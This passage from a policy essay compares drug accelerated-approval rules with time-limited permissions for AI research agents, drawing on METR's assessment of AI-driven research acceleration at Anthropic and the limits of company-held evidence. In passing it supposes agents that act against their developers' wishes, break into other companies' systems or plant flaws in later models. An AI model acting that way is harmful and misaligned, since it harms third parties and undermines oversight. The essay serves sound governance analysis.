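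Reliance could also weaken the evidence. METR began a controlled trial in August 2025 to measure how much AI tools speed up programmers, but participants' feedback led it to consider the results unreliable (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). If programmers no longer want to work without AI, it will be hard to recruit them for a trial that takes it away from some of them, just as it was hard to recruit patients for trials of the lymphoma drug Folotyn once doctors had adopted the drug.

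### A permission that lasts 90 days

In a hypothetical example, a regulator lets a company's agent design and run AI experiments by itself for 90 days. The company must report on the agent's monitored work by day 60, which leaves the regulator 30 days to decide on renewal. The report arrives on day 100, so the regulator decides on day 130.

Under the first set of rules, modelled on American accelerated approval, day 90 is only a review date, and the permission continues unless the regulator revokes it. The second set follows the European system, in which a permission continues while a renewal application is pending. Under the third, the permission ends on day 90 whatever the company has filed.

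| | Revocation | Renewal | Fixed expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 60, no report | Regulator gains a reason to act | Company applies and promises the report | Company knows the agent will have to stop |
| Day 90 | Agent keeps working | Agent keeps working | Agent stops |
| Day 100, report arrives | Agent still working | Agent still working | Agent idle |
| Day 130, good report | Agent continues | Regulator renews | Agent restarts after 40 days |
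| Day 130, bad report | Regulator proposes revocation | Agent stops | Agent stays off |

If the report is bad and the company contests the revocation, the agent could keep working much longer. A case as quick as Pepaxto's, the fastest of the three contested drug withdrawals, would take seven and a half months and end on about day 358. This assumes the regulator acts as soon as it has read the report, but FDA took more than a year to propose withdrawal in each of those three cases.

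Renewal avoids the long dispute, but it lets a bad agent work for 40 days after its permission should have ended. Fixed expiry prevents this but leaves a good agent idle for 40 days. The better choice depends on how often late reports are bad. If one in ten is bad, fixed expiry is better only if a bad agent does more than nine times as much harm in a day as a good agent does good. If half are bad, the daily harm only has to exceed the daily benefit.

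Late reports probably contain bad results more often than punctual ones because, as with drugs, a company that expects bad results gains most from delay. A permission that expires on a fixed date removes most of that gain, since the company earns nothing from an idle agent. It also gives the company a reason to submit a poor report on time, so the regulator would need to be willing to reject it.

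Under a scheme like Shajari's, the agent could continue after day 90 with a person approving each experiment. Alternatively, it could finish experiments already under way but start no new ones, much as Canada has done with patients on Tavneos. Either approach would make a late report less disruptive than a complete stop would, so a regulator might be less tempted to grant an extension.

### Evidence that the company holds

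All three sets of rules depend on evidence from the company. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is a good guide to how difficult this can be, even when the company cooperates. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing employees and studying internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

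METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

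That is a legitimate reason, and METR was still free to publish its main conclusions. Drug regulators also see confidential data that the public does not, but FDA can demand data as a condition of approval, while METR worked by invitation. Outsiders cannot check whether they would have reached the same conclusion, which matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

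A company's public account can also be accurate yet more reassuring than its private one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that it was "plausible" the true figure was higher.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). In May, METR (2026) had judged that an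 earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

If a permission could be renewed only while acceleration stayed below a factor of two, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would not show whether to renew it, and the decision would depend on who had the burden of proof. If the company had to prove that acceleration was below two, the permission would end, as HeartSheet's approval did in Japan. If the regulator had to prove that acceleration had reached two, it would probably have to let the agent continue.

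Secrecy may be less of an obstacle for some kinds of evidence. METR's pilot with four companies earlier in the year dealt with the risk of agents acting against their developers' wishes, and the companies withheld little of importance beyond what the report disclosed. Information about misbehaviour is embarrassing, but it is less useful to competitors than knowing how to train better models. A regulator could therefore publish much of the safety evidence and keep the commercial data confidential.

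### Where the comparison fails

A drug stays the same substance throughout its trial, but an AI agent can get a new model, new tools or new instructions during its permission, and some agents also change their own memory and skills as they work. METR published its review of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, 113 days later, which is longer than the whole permission in the example. Even the eleven weeks METR spent at the company would have missed a day-60 deadline.

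Fast change makes old evidence less useful, which strengthens the case for short permissions, but an expiry date alone is not enough. If the company replaces the agent's model on day 10 of a 90-day permission, the evidence behind the permission may no longer apply for the remaining 80 days. Shajari's approach of reviewing the permission whenever a relevant change occurs would handle this better than a fixed expiry date, although someone would have to decide which changes are relevant.

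An AI company also has more control over the evidence than a drug's sponsor does. A sponsor usually runs the confirmatory trial, but thousands of outside doctors prescribe the drug, and independent researchers can study prescriptions and patients' records. When an AI company uses an agent for its own research, it is the user and also holds nearly all the records. Outsiders might never learn of an agent that works only inside the company unless something went badly wrong.

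Stopping an agent by mistake is easier to reverse than withdrawing a drug by mistake. The company can keep a copy of the agent and restart it when the evidence arrives, whereas a man with Duchenne muscular dystrophy who stops taking an effective drug may permanently lose muscle. Fixed expiry dates are therefore easier to defend for agents than for drugs, and the regulator is freer to act on weak evidence.

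Letting an agent continue by mistake may be harder to undo than leaving an ineffective drug on the market. When a drug doesn't work, the harm falls mainly on the people who take it, and it stops growing once they stop. An agent that breaks into other companies' systems harms people who never agreed to its use. If an agent introduces a flaw into the next model, that flaw can remain after the agent is switched off.

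### The case against time limits

The main argument against time limits is that they would stop useful work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is even partly right, people would die because AI research was delayed, although they would not know that the delay was the reason. Amodei still wants to slow down so that safety work can catch up, but thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

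Stopping the agents would also stop some safety work. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and Parekh notes that its models did much of the finding. A rule that switched off every agent on day 90 would have interrupted that work. Anthropic's 14-day wait avoids the problem by exempting safety and security research. A time-limited permission could include the same exemption, but the company would have an incentive to describe other research as safety work.

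A company that lost 40 days because of a late report, as in the example, could fall behind a rival with weaker safeguards, especially one in a country without such rules. Forty days is close to the six weeks by which Anthropic has delayed training its next model. Amodei considers that a lot of time, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This concern is weaker if every major developer has the same deadlines, because a company can then avoid the stop by reporting on time.

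Another objection is that nobody has defined what the evidence should prove. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* questions what it would mean to prove a model safe. The Cato Institute (2026) complains that under the voluntary American review, officials have held back models without explaining why they were too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. A time limit would make such vagueness a bigger problem, because the company would face it again every 90 days. The regulator could reduce this problem by setting the test on day 1, as FDA must now do for confirmatory trials, but it would first need to know which measurements predict serious harm.

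*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* also argues that requiring approval for tools that generate speech could violate the US Constitution. This objection is stronger against a rule about releasing chatbots to the public than against one about experiments inside a company.

Staffing frequent reviews looks manageable by comparison. If each review took as much work as METR's assessment, reviewing one company four times a year would need a little over two full-time people. But suitable experts are scarce, and disputes would take much more of their time, as FDA found with Pepaxto.

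Frequent reviews might also become routine. A regulator that renewed a permission every 90 days without trouble could easily stop looking closely, and the company would plan on the next renewal. Europe kept renewing Translarna for eight years after its disappointing study. Over the same period, a research agent on 90-day permissions would be renewed more than 30 times, and its work would become part of many later models.
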